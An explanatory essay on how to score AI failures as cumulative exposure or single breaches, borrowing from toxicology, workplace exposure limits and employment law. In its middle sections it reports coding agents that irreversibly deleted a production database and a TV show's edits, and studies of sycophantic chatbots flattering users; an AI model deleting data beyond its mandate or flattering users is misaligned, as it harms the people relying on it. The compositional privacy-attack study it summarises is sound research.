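# Scoring AI Failures as Cumulative Exposure or as Single Breaches

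## What toxicology means by dose, threshold and ceiling

A deployment safety metric is a number, computed from an AI system's behaviour in real use, that measures how much harm the system does or risks. Real use produces too many events to judge one by one, so the metric needs an aggregation rule, a formula that combines scored events into one result. The rule may be a sum, average, maximum or pass/fail test, and the choice can determine which of two systems looks safer.

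Suppose one assistant flatters its user a little every day, calling an ordinary business plan impressive or taking the user's side in a quarrel with a sister. No single reply is worth a complaint, and any harm the flattery does comes from repetition. A second assistant behaves well all year except on one afternoon, when it shows a user a stranger's medical record. Once the user has read the record, nothing the assistant does later can make it private again.

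Suppose a reviewer gives each day's flattery 1 point of harm and the disclosure 100 points. Over a hundred days, both assistants total 100 points, an average of 1 point a day, but their worst days differ a hundredfold. Both ways of scoring are calculated correctly, but they rest on different assumptions about how harm comes about, and the reviewer adopts one by picking a formula.

Toxicologists have argued about such assumptions for about a century, because some chemicals injure by building up slowly and others injure within minutes. Much of their vocabulary also applies to AI systems. An exposure is one contact between a person and a possibly harmful output or action of the system. The dose is the total exposure a person has received, counting both its intensity and its amount. Toxicology has no ready word for a breach, which is a single event that counts as a failure by itself and stays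 on the record whatever happens later. Disclosing the medical record is clearly a breach, but experiments are needed to determine whether flattery behaves like a dose.

### Dose-response curves

A dose-response curve relates the dose to the size or probability of the harm. In the US Environmental Protection Agency's guide *Conducting a Human Health Risk Assessment*, one curve can describe either likelihood or severity. IUPAC's *dose-response and dose-effect relationships* (2014), an entry in the international dictionary of chemistry terms, is stricter. It uses "dose-response" only for the share of individuals who show an all-or-none effect, such as death or cancer, and "dose-effect" for the size of a graded change. The distinction matters for AI systems because "twice the harm" might mean that twice as many users are harmed or that the same users are harmed more severely.

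The simplest dose-response curve is a straight line through the origin. Every exposure, however small, adds some risk, and doubling the dose doubles the risk. For chemicals that seem to work this way, EPA draws a line from the lower end of the observed data down to zero and multiplies a person's exposure by the slope. Some scientists strongly dispute the straight line at low doses, as EPA acknowledges in the case of radiation. If the slope is 1 in 100,000 per unit of dose and a thousand people receive 1 unit each, the expected number of illnesses is 1,000 × 1 ÷ 100,000, or 0.01. The expected number is the same if one person receives all 1,000 units, because on a straight line it depends only on the total dose and not on how the dose is spread.

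Other curves stay at zero up to some dose, called the no-effect threshold, and then rise. If the threshold is 5 units, the thousand people who receive 1 unit each are unharmed, and all the harm falls on the one person who receives 1,000 units. People differ in sensitivity, so EPA treats the lowest individual threshold as the threshold for the population.

Experimenters cannot observe a no-effect threshold directly, so they use the highest dose they tested at which harm did not rise significantly. That dose depends partly on how many animals they used. If a dose harms one animal in a hundred, a group of fifty has about a 61% chance of showing no harm (0.99^50). To set a reference dose, EPA divides the dose from the study by uncertainty factors, generally 10 for extrapolating from animals to humans and another 10 for differences among humans. A study dose of 50 milligrams per kilogram a day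 thus becomes a reference dose of 0.5.

EPA's *Risk Assessment for Other Effects* scores a person's exposure by dividing it by the reference level, and warns against reading the ratio as a probability. A ratio of 2 is more worrying than a ratio of 1, but it does not mean twice the chance of illness. An AI safety metric that reports "exposure as a multiple of the acceptable level" would need the same warning.

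Some dose-response curves are U-shaped, meaning that harm first falls and then rises as the dose increases. For example, too little iron causes anaemia and too much is poisonous. An AI assistant's medical warnings might follow the same pattern if giving none leaves users ignorant and giving one in every reply teaches them to stop reading the warnings. A sum of exposures cannot score such a harm correctly, because a lower sum always counts as better.

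### Haber's rule

Dose has two ingredients, intensity and duration, and the oldest way to combine them is to multiply. Fritz Haber, the chemist who directed German research on gas warfare in the First World War, used the formula

C × t = k

where C is the concentration of a gas in the air, t is the time an animal breathes it, and k is a constant for a given gas and a given effect. According to Witschi (1999), in *Some Notes on the History of Haber’s Law*, Haber took k for a lethal dose of phosgene to be 450, in milligrams per cubic metre times minutes, from experiments on cats. So 15 milligrams for 30 minutes should be as deadly as 45 for 10 minutes or 90 for 5.

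Haber's rule, which holds that toxic effect depends on concentration multiplied by exposure time, was never exact. Haber's colleague Ferdinand Flury recorded three phosgene exposures with the same product, 500, and the cats survived two of them but died after the third. Still, the rule was a decent approximation for phosgene. An additive metric applies the same rule to scores by summing or averaging exposures, so that many small ones can equal one large one. For example, fifty days of flattery at intensity 2 give the same total as ten days at intensity 10.

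With hydrogen cyanide the rule breaks down badly. In the figures that Witschi reproduces from Flury, two minutes at 500 milligrams killed, a product of 1,000. At 150 milligrams a cat survived for 40 minutes, a product of 6,000, and death came only with an exposure of 70 minutes, a product of 10,500. At 125 milligrams a cat lived through three hours, sick, with a product of 22,500. Flury's explanation was that the body detoxifies the poison, and he subtracted a constant e for it:

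(C − e) × t = k

The cat figures allow a rough check. The deaths at 500 milligrams for two minutes and at 150 for seventy minutes together imply an e of about 140 and a k of about 720. With those values, the formula correctly predicts whether the cat lived or died in eight of the other nine entries. The exception is a cat that died after two hours at 40 milligrams, a concentration at which the formula predicts no effect. Flury himself thought it theoretically unsatisfactory to assume that the body disposes of everything below a fixed concentration, but he kept the formula because it was good enough for the data he had.

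At the other extreme, the liver carcinogen butter yellow is perhaps the best candidate for measuring exposure as a plain sum of doses. In the 1940s, Hermann Druckrey fed it to rats at very different daily rates and found that a 200-gram rat developed tumours after about 1,000 milligrams in total, whether it received them over 34 days or 350. When the experiment ran over most of a lifetime, an even smaller total was enough. Druckrey concluded that the effect was irreversible from the smallest dose onward and that each further dose added to it.

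Whether exposures add up depends on both the chemical and the particular harm. Witschi describes ozone experiments with an identical exposure schedule and two different measurements. Haber's rule held for protein in the fluid of the lungs, but for the renewal of cells in the airways, concentration mattered more than the product of concentration and time. Similarly, the same flattery might add up in its effect on a user's self-confidence but not in its effect on the user's friendships.

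### Average limits and ceilings

Air in a workplace varies over the day, and a regulator has to decide which variations to tolerate. The American answer is in 29 CFR 1910.1000, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Occupational Safety and Health Standards* (2016). For many substances it limits the average over an eight-hour shift:

E = (C₁T₁ + C₂T₂ + … + CₙTₙ) ÷ 8

Each term in the time-weighted average is a concentration multiplied by the hours a worker spent in it, so the average is Haber's product with a fixed divisor. Carbon monoxide has a limit on this average of 50 parts per million (ppm). Chlorine instead has a ceiling of 1 ppm, which exposure may not exceed even once, whatever the average.

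Some substances have both an average limit and a ceiling. The regulation gives the example of an imaginary "Substance A", which has an average limit of 10 ppm and a ceiling of 25 ppm. Its concentration may exceed the ceiling, up to 50 ppm, for at most ten minutes in a shift. OSHA, the agency that enforces these rules, lists the same figures for benzene in its annotated tables, *Permissible Exposure Limits*, but only for industries exempt from a stricter benzene standard.

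Now let a worker spend one hour at 30 ppm and seven hours at 2. The average is (1 × 30 + 7 × 2) ÷ 8 = 5.5, comfortably inside the limit of 10. The hour at 30 breaks the ceiling of 25, and at sixty minutes it is far too long for the ten-minute exception. Other shifts give other combinations:

| Shift | 8-hour average | Average limit of 10 | Ceiling of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour at 30, 7 hours at 2 | 5.5 | passes | fails |
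| 8 hours at 5.5 | 5.5 | passes | passes |
| 8 hours at 12 | 12 | fails | passes |
| 1 hour at 80, 7 hours at 0 | 10 | passes | fails |

The top two shifts deliver the same dose, but only one breaks the ceiling. The shift at a steady 12 stays under the ceiling but exceeds the average limit, so a ceiling cannot replace the average. In the last row, exposure is eight times the average limit for one hour and zero for the rest of the shift. ACGIH's *TLV Chemical Substances Introduction*, guidance from an American association of industrial hygienists, warns against averaging exposure in this way.

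ACGIH sets ceilings mainly because some substances act fast. Their limit has to be based on the concentration that triggers the quick response, and an eight-hour average is unsuitable for that. ACGIH also wants some control on peaks for substances with no acute effect documented so far. As a rule of thumb, exposure may exceed three times the average limit for no more than fifteen minutes at a time, on no more than four occasions a day, and should never exceed five times the limit. The threefold figure comes from the statistics of well-controlled processes, where, with a typical spread of readings, only about 5 per cent exceed 3.13 times the geometric mean. Frequent high readings therefore suggest that the process itself is out of control. This reason for limiting peaks doesn't depend on a documented harm, so it could also apply to an AI system whose worst outputs have so far hurt nobody.

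A ceiling can miss a brief spike if the measurement period is too long. Where instant monitoring is not feasible, the Code of Federal Regulations lets an employer test many ceilings with a fifteen-minute average. One minute at 150 ppm followed by fourteen minutes of clean air averages 10 ppm, which would pass a ceiling of 25 ppm. Anyone who sets a ceiling for an AI system also has to decide how much of a conversation to score at once, because averaging over a long and otherwise harmless conversation can hide a terrible reply.

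### Three questions inside one word

The word "threshold" is therefore easy to misread. IUPAC's *Glossary of Terms Used in Toxicology* defines it as a dose or concentration below which a defined effect will not occur. The glossary also defines a "threshold limit value-ceiling", a concentration that exposure should not exceed at any point in the working day. A claim that an AI harm "has a threshold" could mean either, and the practical conclusions are nearly opposite. If the threshold is a no-effect level, even a thousand small exposures may cause no harm. A ceiling prohibits a single large exposure but doesn't establish that smaller ones are acceptable. For example, eight hours at 12 ppm is well below the ceiling for Substance A but still illegal.

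A no-effect threshold is a claim about how bodies respond, which an experiment can refute, whereas a ceiling is a rule that somebody adopts. That rule may include a safety margin and may take into account what factories can achieve. ACGIH says that its limits are not fine lines between safe and dangerous, and that they will not protect every worker.

It helps to drop the word for a moment and ask what people want to know when they use it.

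The shape of the dose-response curve near zero determines whether small exposures count at all. Druckrey thought they did for butter yellow. Flury's formula for cyanide discards them, though the death of one cat gives reason to doubt this. For the flattering assistant, the curve determines whether a reviewer should include mild compliments in the score or may ignore them.

Whether a harm depends on the total exposure or the peak is a separate question from whether small exposures do harm. Flury's formula ignores low concentrations and then adds up everything above them, so a harm can have a no-effect threshold and still depend on the total. The number of peaks can still matter when peaks are the main concern. A pass/fail ceiling gives the same result for one leaked medical record as for fifty, which is enough to decide whether a system failed but not how badly.

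Toxicology accounts for two processes that a plain sum of doses leaves out. Clearance removes the substance from the body, and repair mends the damage. If a person takes in 1 unit a day and clears half of what is present each day, the load just after each intake levels off at 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2 units. With 10 per cent clearance it levels off at 10, and with none it grows for as long as exposure lasts. Repair can be much slower than clearance. Rats eliminate half of a dose of the carcinogen diethylnitrosamine in about ten minutes, but the damage that potent carcinogens do to DNA typically takes weeks or months to fade, so damage from daily doses accumulates even though the chemical is soon gone. Similarly, a user may forget a flattering message by evening but keep the inflated opinion it gave them.

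Clearance and repair can bring a load down towards zero but not below it, so no credit is left for later exposure. The regulation for Substance A requires a worker's peak to be "compensated" by lower exposure in the same shift, which means keeping the shift's total within the average limit. Ten minutes at 50 ppm use up 500 of the 4,800 ppm-minutes that this limit allows, so the other 470 minutes must average no more than about 9.1 ppm. Clean air adds nothing to the total but cannot reduce it, and the divisor stays at eight hours. A metric that divides by the number of conversations has no fixed divisor, so its operator can halve the score by adding enough harmless conversations to double their number.

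Doctors can reverse some poisonings with antidotes, and a nerve-agent victim who gets the right drugs within minutes may live. An antidote works on the person who was poisoned, through a tested mechanism, and doesn't change the record of the exposure. Offsetting, which also arises in AI training, means letting good results lower the score given to bad ones, and it usually has no such mechanism. A correction that reaches the flattered user might work as an antidote, which an experiment could test, but polite replies to a thousand other people don't reduce the dose that this user received.

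## Sorting failures into those that add up and those that count singly

A reviewer choosing an aggregation rule can start by asking six questions, in order, about one type of failure at a time.

1. Is one event enough to do serious harm? If it is, every event is a breach and goes on the record by itself. If it isn't, any serious harm has to come from repetition or combination.
2. Can anyone undo the harm? A repair cuts the harm short, so a score for harm done may take it into account. The breach stays on the record either way.
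3. Does a second event hurt the same person more than the first did, less, or equally? Only equal harm justifies a plain sum. If the second event adds nothing, the reviewer should count people and not events.
4. Does the effect fade between events? If it does, old exposures should lose weight over time, as they do with a chemical that the body clears.
5. Is there an identifiable victim whom later benefits to other people do not repay? If there is, the score should allow no offsetting.
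6. Does one event show that a safeguard has failed everywhere? If it does, the event is also evidence about people whom the system has not harmed yet, and nobody should wait for a second one.

A failure can be serious the first time and still get worse with repetition, so a yes to the opening question doesn't settle how to score it. Such a failure needs two scores, a count of breaches and a running total of exposure.

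### Five failures put to the questions

Some of the answers in this table are judgements that experiments could overturn.

| Failure | One event enough? | Can it be undone? | Second event, same person | Fades? | Victim whom others' benefits don't repay? | Safeguard failed everywhere? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | Rarely, except in a crisis | Partly | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | Rarely | Both |
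| Biased ranking of job candidates | Yes, if it costs an interview | Seldom | Another lost chance | No | Yes | Yes, where one model ranks everyone | Both |
| Disclosure of private data | Yes | Rarely | Less for the same fact, often more for a new one | Slowly | Yes | Often | Breach, plus a check on combinations |
| Irreversible deletion by an agent | Yes | Only if copies survive | Depends on what is left | No | Yes | Often | Breach |
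| Sexual images of a real person without consent | Yes | Rarely | Further harm | Not while copies circulate | Yes | Yes, if a plain request was enough | Breach, counted per image |

The harm from flattery mostly builds up over many replies, but one reply may be enough to cause harm if, for example, the assistant praises a user in a manic episode for stopping their medication. *Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2026), a taxonomy of emotional harms from AI, classes bad replies in a moment of crisis as single-turn harm. It classes over-dependence and the reinforcement of harmful behaviour as harms of prolonged exposure, in which a reviewer may find no single output to flag. A reviewer who scores only breaches will therefore catch the reply about medication but miss over-dependence. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), an analysis of 1,331 incidents involving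 children, finds that evaluators currently test one turn at a time, so they can miss a child becoming emotionally dependent over weeks of conversation in which every reply complies with policy. A collection of incidents can reveal this gap but can't show how often dependence follows.

Biased ranking is harder to classify. Suppose a model takes 1 point out of 100 from every applicant over fifty, and the employer interviews the top ten. Most of those applicants were nowhere near the cut and lose nothing. The one who slips from tenth to eleventh loses an interview, which the group's average loss of 1 point doesn't show. For that applicant the ranking is a breach, but it also adds up, since the same model may rank that applicant at twenty employers. Across all applicants the penalty is a standing condition, a continuing low-level harm to many people with no single event marking its start or end.

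One ranking rarely proves bias. An investigator usually has to compare hundreds of rankings, or rerun them without the applicants' ages, to see the pattern. So the evidence accumulates even when the harm was complete on the first day, and a reviewer who confuses the evidence with the harm will classify lost interviews as cumulative harms because they took a long time to find.

Private data is hard to delete once it has been disclosed. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026), a study of how AI agents assemble profiles of people, notes that public information survives in caches, mirrors, archives and republished copies after someone removes the original. Showing the same medical record to the same reader twice adds almost no exposure, but showing it to a new reader adds a good deal, so counting readers is more informative than counting messages. Some facts also become less useful with time, as an old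 address mostly does to a stalker once the person moves, though a diagnosis may stay sensitive.

Whether anyone can undo a deletion may depend on something outside the AI system. In April 2026 a coding agent erased the live database of PocketOS, a rental-management platform, and all its backups. The deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The cloud provider, Railway, at first indicated that it could not recover the data, but Tom's Hardware then reported that Railway had restored it, apparently in full. A television production seems to have fared worse. An agent with access to its server reportedly wiped a finished season and months of work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*.

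PocketOS got its data back because Railway had kept a copy, and the agent deserves no credit for that. A metric of harm done can fairly record a long outage instead of a lost business, but a metric of risk should score the deletion as a permanent loss, because the next customer's provider may not keep a copy.

A sexual image of a real person, made without consent, is a single breach by nearly every criterion. One image is enough to harm the person in it, copies can survive attempts to delete it, and helpful answers to other people don't make up for that harm. How much the event reveals about the safeguard depends on how the user got the image. If a plain request worked, it will probably work for anyone who has a photograph of someone. If it took days of elaborate trickery, the image is weaker evidence that other users could do the same, but the harm to the victim is no smaller.

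### Harmless pieces that become harmful together

A third class of failure has no single harmful event to count and no small harms to add up. The standard example is a set of facts that jointly identify a person. The privacy researcher Latanya Sweeney identified the medical record of William Weld, governor of Massachusetts, in supposedly anonymous data by using his postcode, birth date and sex. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, calculated that this match had a 77 per cent chance of being correct. Had the record also given his number of children (five), which hardly anyone would call a secret, the chance would have been 99.8 per cent.

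Their formula for the chance of a correct match, slightly rearranged, is

κ = (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ) ÷ (n × p)

where n is the size of the population and p is the probability that a random member has the given combination of facts. Take a city of a million people in which one person in 100 is a nurse, one in 365 has a birthday on 3 March and one in 100 keeps a greyhound, and assume that these facts are independent. An assistant that reveals only the job gives a stranger a 0.01 per cent chance of naming the right person. The job and the birthday together give about 4 per cent, and all three facts give about 87 per cent. Taken separately, the three facts carry chances of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.01 per cent. An additive metric would report a total of 0.06 per cent, too low by a factor of more than a thousand.

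This differs from a no-effect threshold, where enough of the same substance eventually does harm. A stranger who hears about the greyhound a thousand times learns no more than one who hears about it once, because identification requires *different* facts.

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, found the same tendency in real posts. They split the film discussions of each of 9,781 Reddit users into two profiles, one from the largest film forum and one from five smaller forums, and had language models match the profiles. At a setting where nine in ten proposed matches were correct, the models found 3.1 per cent of users who had mentioned one film in both profiles and 48.1 per cent of those who had mentioned ten or more. The extra films may not explain the whole gap, because the two groups are different people and heavy posters also leave more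 text to compare.

The pieces can also come from different systems. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, uses "inference" for a secret that someone can deduce from one response and "composition" for one that takes two or more. Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) built 119 test scenarios around composition in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*. In their running example, one agent matches customer numbers to names, another holds purchase records and a third holds insurance claims. Together, the agents' answers reveal that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, has bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test, which suggests he is worried about his heart.

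When each agent reasoned only about its own data, the attacker worked out more than 60 per cent of the sensitive facts. This is close to a worst case, because the researchers gave the attacker a correct plan. In one defence, the agents pooled their records of past questions and any one of them could veto an answer. This defence blocked 86 to 90 per cent of sensitive queries, while 66 to 70 per cent of the harmless tasks still succeeded. Like those agents, a scorer needs a record of everything that one recipient has learned from all of the agents.

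In Patil and colleagues' mathematical model, an attacker who has collected enough fragments enters a state it never leaves. The harm builds up across answers and ends as a breach. The breach will be logged at the last answer, although that answer may be no worse than the ones before it, so the reviewer should attribute the failure to the whole set of answers.

### Why accumulation is more than a count

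*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) argues that accumulation is more than a count of small failures, and combined details are one of several reasons it gives. Repeating an answer can make it seem more credible, so the tenth repetition may not be the same exposure as the first. A request for personal information can become more persuasive once the user trusts the assistant. Institutions that keep relying on similar AI recommendations may entrench a bias across many decisions. A later reply can also correct an earlier mistake.

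The same actions may have different consequences in a different order, but their sum stays the same. For example, one assistant might ask for a user's home address on the first day and then offer thirty days of reassurance, while another offers the thirty days of reassurance first and then asks. Both send the same messages and get the same total, but the second assistant's user seems much more likely to give the address.

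In arguing their position, Li and colleagues describe a possible chain in which flattery keeps a user talking, the user reveals sensitive details, and the system exploits those details to steer the user. They acknowledge that existing studies do not establish the whole chain, and that social media research suggests mechanisms to look for in AI but does not prove that they operate there. Their argument is a good reason to record a user's history of exposures, but it does not justify treating every long history as harmful.

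They also argue that single events and long trajectories can overlap, since a trajectory may contain recognisable incidents and accumulated effects may contribute to a later catastrophe. Here they build on *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024), which applies a similar distinction to risks of human extinction or unrecoverable decline. The decisive hypothesis is that the danger comes from an abrupt, large-scale event, while the accumulative hypothesis is that smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

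In Kasirzadeh's account, a decisive catastrophe starts from one superintelligent system, reaches almost every part of society and accelerates immediately. An accumulative one starts from many AI systems, spreads through particular clusters of institutions and wears down their capacity to recover. In the paper's 2040 scenario, manipulation, insecure devices, surveillance and mass unemployment have already done this damage when an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents.

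An incident log of that scenario would show one enormous breach on the day of the attack. The years before it would explain much of the damage, since a more resilient society might have recovered from the same blackout. Something similar could happen to one person if a single callous reply comes after months of withdrawing from friends. The severity of a breach can depend on earlier exposure, so when a failure needs both scores, the reviewer should read them together.

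The scenario is a thought experiment, and Kasirzadeh considers the objection that nobody could track so many small disruptions in practice. Kasirzadeh replies that the complexity is realistic and calls for better monitoring, which still requires significant development. This defends the hypothesis reasonably well, but it doesn't provide a way to measure accumulation today.

### Discrete acts and hostile environments

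American employment law already counts wrongs in two ways. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Railroad Passenger Corporation v. Morgan* (2002). Abner Morgan, a Black employee of the railway Amtrak, complained of particular punishments and also of racial jokes and epithets from managers over several years. The law gave him 300 days to file a charge after an unlawful practice "occurred", so the Court had to decide when each kind of wrong occurs.

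A discrete act, such as a firing or a refusal to hire, promote or transfer, is a separate violation with its own deadline, which runs from the day the act happens. All nine justices agreed that Morgan could not recover for discrete acts outside the 300 days, though he could still use them as background evidence. The majority called a hostile work environment "different in kind", because it rests on the cumulative effect of acts that may not justify a lawsuit individually. The entire series is one violation, and a charge is in time if any contributing act falls within the deadline. Hostile acts on days 1 to 100 and one more on day 401 can form a single claim if the last act belongs to the same pattern, but certain steps by the employer in between can separate the last act from the earlier ones.

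A biased ranking that keeps an applicant from getting a job would be a discrete act, while an assistant that demeans an employee every week would look more like a hostile environment. In judging a hostile environment, courts consider how frequent and severe the conduct is, whether it is threatening or humiliating or merely offensive, and whether it interferes with the person's work. A count of remarks would measure only frequency.

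Four justices disagreed about the time limit. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote for them and accepted that a hostile environment can't be completely reduced to particular acts, but she would have treated each day of exposure as a separate occurrence and let the old days expire. Designers of a running total also have to choose between a rolling window and a full history. O'Connor's reasons were lost evidence and fairness to defendants, which matter in a lawsuit but have little to do with injury. The designers of a safety metric have a better reason to drop an old exposure if its effect has faded.

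The Court was interpreting a filing deadline, so its categories can't prove that AI harms divide in the same way, but they do show that an institution can apply both methods to one complainant's history. Both methods can even use the same facts, as with the plaintiffs discussed in *The Ends Justify the Means* (Barrett, 2009), who use the same facts in a discrete-act claim and a hostile-environment claim. A safety reviewer can likewise record one crisis reply both as a breach and as part of the user's total, as long as nobody adds the two scores together, which would count the reply twice.

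### Is it all just severity?

One objection is that the sorting is unnecessary, because a single sum would handle both kinds of failure if a compliment got a very small number and a leaked medical record a very large one. Seriousness does come in degrees, and two careful reviewers may disagree about how much harm counts as "serious". The law on hostile environments also lets severity substitute for frequency to some extent, since it covers conduct that is "severe or pervasive".

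But the severity of a harm doesn't determine whether it accumulates. An assistant that tells a user about their own surprise party does a trivial harm, but one message does all of it and nobody can undo it. At the other extreme, Ifländer and colleagues cite a teenager who died by suicide after a recommendation system had shown them more than 20,000 pieces of self-harm content, and attribute the harm to the accumulation rather than to any single item.

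Ifländer and colleagues call single-turn, multi-turn and long-term harms "qualitatively distinct rather than merely different in duration". They make this claim in a taxonomy, without experimental evidence, but the arithmetic of how harms accumulate and fade supports part of it. If two failures do equal harm each day but only one has effects that fade, their cumulative harms will end up very different, so severity per event alone cannot predict the total.

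The sceptic could give breaches an enormous weight in the sum, though whether any weight is large enough is a separate question. A better fix is to let each event's severity depend on what the same person has already experienced, so that the tenth compliment or the third identifying fact gets a different score from the first. That would keep everything on one scale, but to set the scores, the reviewer would have to know whether the effect fades, whether a second event hurts more and what the recipient has already learned.

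## Measuring whether repeated exposure to an AI system does harm

To score a chatbot's tenth compliment correctly, a reviewer needs to know how the first nine affected the user. Toxicologists study such questions by giving different doses to different groups, and since 2025 several research teams have run similar experiments with chatbots.

### What a dose-response study needs

Suppose researchers want to know whether the effects of flattery accumulate. If they give half of their participants a flattering assistant and the other half a neutral one, they can learn whether flattery has an effect, but not the shape of the dose-response curve. A straight line, a curve that stays flat up to a threshold, and a curve that peaks in the middle can all pass through the same two points. To tell these apart, the researchers need to test several levels of flattery.

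Researchers should also assign people to levels of exposure at random. People who seek out a flattering assistant may already be lonelier or more confident than others, and random assignment spreads such differences roughly evenly across the groups.

The study should vary both the number of sessions and their intensity. One group could have twenty sessions at intensity 1, another ten at intensity 2, and a third five at intensity 4. Haber's rule predicts equal harm in all three groups, because the number of sessions multiplied by intensity is 20 in each. If the group with twenty mild sessions fares worst, repetition matters more than the rule predicts, but if the group with five intense sessions fares worst, the reviewer should be more concerned about peak intensity than total exposure.

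A group that has only one session shows how much of an effect a single session produces. Researchers should question this group right after its session and again at the end of the experiment. If they question it only at the end, an effect that one session caused but that has since faded will look like an effect that only repetition can produce. All the groups should also answer questions some weeks after they stop using the system, to show how fast an effect fades.

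Averages can hide harm to a few people. If 5 people in 100 worsen by 20 points and the other 95 improve by 1 point, the average falls by only 0.05 points. Researchers therefore also need to report how individuals changed.

### Five levels of warmth

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment fairly close to this design. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* studies "relationship-seeking" behaviour, in which a chatbot jokes, claims to have feelings and experiences, confides in the user and acts as if it were invested in the friendship.

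The researchers set the dose by steering, which means adding a fixed pattern of numbers to a language model's internal activity while it writes. A multiplier called λ (lambda) sets how much of the pattern they add. At λ = 1 the model is at its warmest, at 0 it behaves as usual, and at −1, where they subtract the pattern, it is cold and formal. The experiment used λ values of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.

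Written instructions would have been simpler, but they control the dose less reliably. When simulated users asked a model to change its manner mid-conversation, models following written instructions shifted by 3.9 to 4.5 points on a ten-point scale, while strongly steered models shifted by less than 0.25. In a preliminary study in which 297 people judged conversations at different settings, perceived warmth rose linearly with λ and the model stayed coherent.

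In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to a steered version of the open model Llama 3.1 for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Of these, 1,996 had at least one conversation and 1,820 reached the end. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the five levels, to emotional topics or debates about UK policy, and to a chatbot with or without memory of earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered further questions about a month later.

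Participants found the model most appealing at λ = 0.5, which also produced the most attachment, the strongest sense of the chatbot as a friend and the greatest wish for future AI companionship. All of these were weaker at λ = 1. On these results, a metric that gives more points for warmer behaviour would wrongly rank the warmest model as the riskiest for attachment. By the researchers' scoring, the median model released in 2025 corresponds to a λ of about 0.28. Making such a model somewhat warmer might increase attachment, but making it extremely warm might put people off.

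The advantage of warmth also shrank over time. Participants rated each conversation from 0 to 100, and the relationship-seeking (warm) models scored 11 points higher for engagement than the relationship-avoiding (cold) ones in the first session, but only 4 points higher by the twentieth. Engagement ratings fell by 0.17 points per session for the warm models and rose by 0.19 for the cold ones, so slightly more than half of the narrowing came from people getting to like the cold models more. A developer who tests users' preferences in a single conversation would miss this change. Ratings of helpfulness hardly differed between warm and cold models at any stage.

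Attachment followed a different pattern. Each week participants rated how far they agreed that they felt sad their conversations were over for the week, a measure called separation distress. It was about 6 points higher with relationship-seeking models. It also rose by about 1.9 points a week across all conditions, and a little faster with warmer models. The final week drove the rise, when participants were about to lose the chatbot for good. A steady build-up should have shown in the second and third weeks too, so the weekly average overstates the evidence for accumulation. Participants' sense that the AI understood them fell by 1.7 points a week.

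Four weeks of conversation with warm, relationship-seeking models brought no measurable benefit to psychosocial health. The researchers combined questionnaires on depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social contact into two scores, one for emotional health and one for social health. The estimated effect on emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05. The estimate for social health was 0.04, also compatible with zero. A large effect on average health over one month, in either direction, is therefore unlikely.

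Topic mattered slightly more than warmth. People who discussed their emotions every day ended with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than people who discussed policy. But compared with people who had only one session, the emotional group was no worse off and the policy group was better off. It is therefore more likely that the emotional conversations did not help than that they did harm, and a metric that counted the gap as harm would be wrong.

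Kirk and colleagues also sorted people by whether their liking for the chatbot and their separation distress rose or fell over the month. Both rose for 45 per cent and fell for 18 per cent. Another 14 per cent liked the chatbot more without becoming more distressed at parting. The remaining 23 per cent liked it less but became more distressed at parting, which the researchers treat as a signal of dependency. The signal is weak for any one person because it uses only the direction of each trend, so even a very slight rise or fall counts.

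The comparison between groups is more informative than the 23 per cent. The pattern was about 4 percentage points more common among people who used a relationship-seeking model than among those who used a relationship-avoiding one, or one extra person in every 23. The difference was about 9 points, or one in 11, between people who discussed emotional topics with a relationship-seeking model and those who discussed policy with a relationship-avoiding one. Average health didn't change in the trial, so a reviewer who looked only at the health averages would have seen no warning sign.

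### One session or many

Comparing people who used the chatbot for a month with people who had a single session gives a first indication of the effect of repetition. At the end of the experiment, participants could finish at once or spend a few more minutes, unpaid, saying goodbye to the chatbot. After a month of use, 44 per cent said goodbye. The odds were about twice as high as after a single session, which implies that roughly 28 per cent of the single-session group said goodbye. The 44 per cent figure alone would therefore overstate the effect of a month's use, since many people are apparently polite even to a chatbot they have just met.

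Relationship-seeking models affected some outcomes only in the study of repeated use. After four weeks, people who had used these models were about 6 points more likely to want AI companionship in future and believed about 5 points more strongly that AI systems are really conscious. Among people who had used them once, neither difference was statistically detectable a month later.

Repetition may explain this, but so may the timing of the questions. The daily users answered on their last day of use, while the single-session group answered these questions after a month without the chatbot, when any effect of their one session might have faded. Kirk and colleagues also recruited the two groups separately, without random assignment, and they warn against reading the comparison as causal. The daily users didn't answer again after a month away, so the trial can't show how long their attachment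 lasted.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, had 992 people discuss relationship problems with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Depending on the version, the chatbot had survey information about the user, a memory of earlier conversations, or neither. Users' views of its competence, usefulness and closeness changed over the week mostly regardless of version, and the researchers attribute the change to repeated exposure. That is plausible, but every participant had the same number of sessions, and answering the same questionnaire five days running might also change the answers. A group with fewer conversations would have helped to rule this out.

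The best evidence so far on flattery comes from Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a chatbot that affirmed their views, one that stayed neutral, one that challenged them, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. Afterwards, people with the flattering version were less satisfied with their real social interactions than people with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They didn't spend less time with others, but their standard of comparison seems to have changed, because they felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people they knew.

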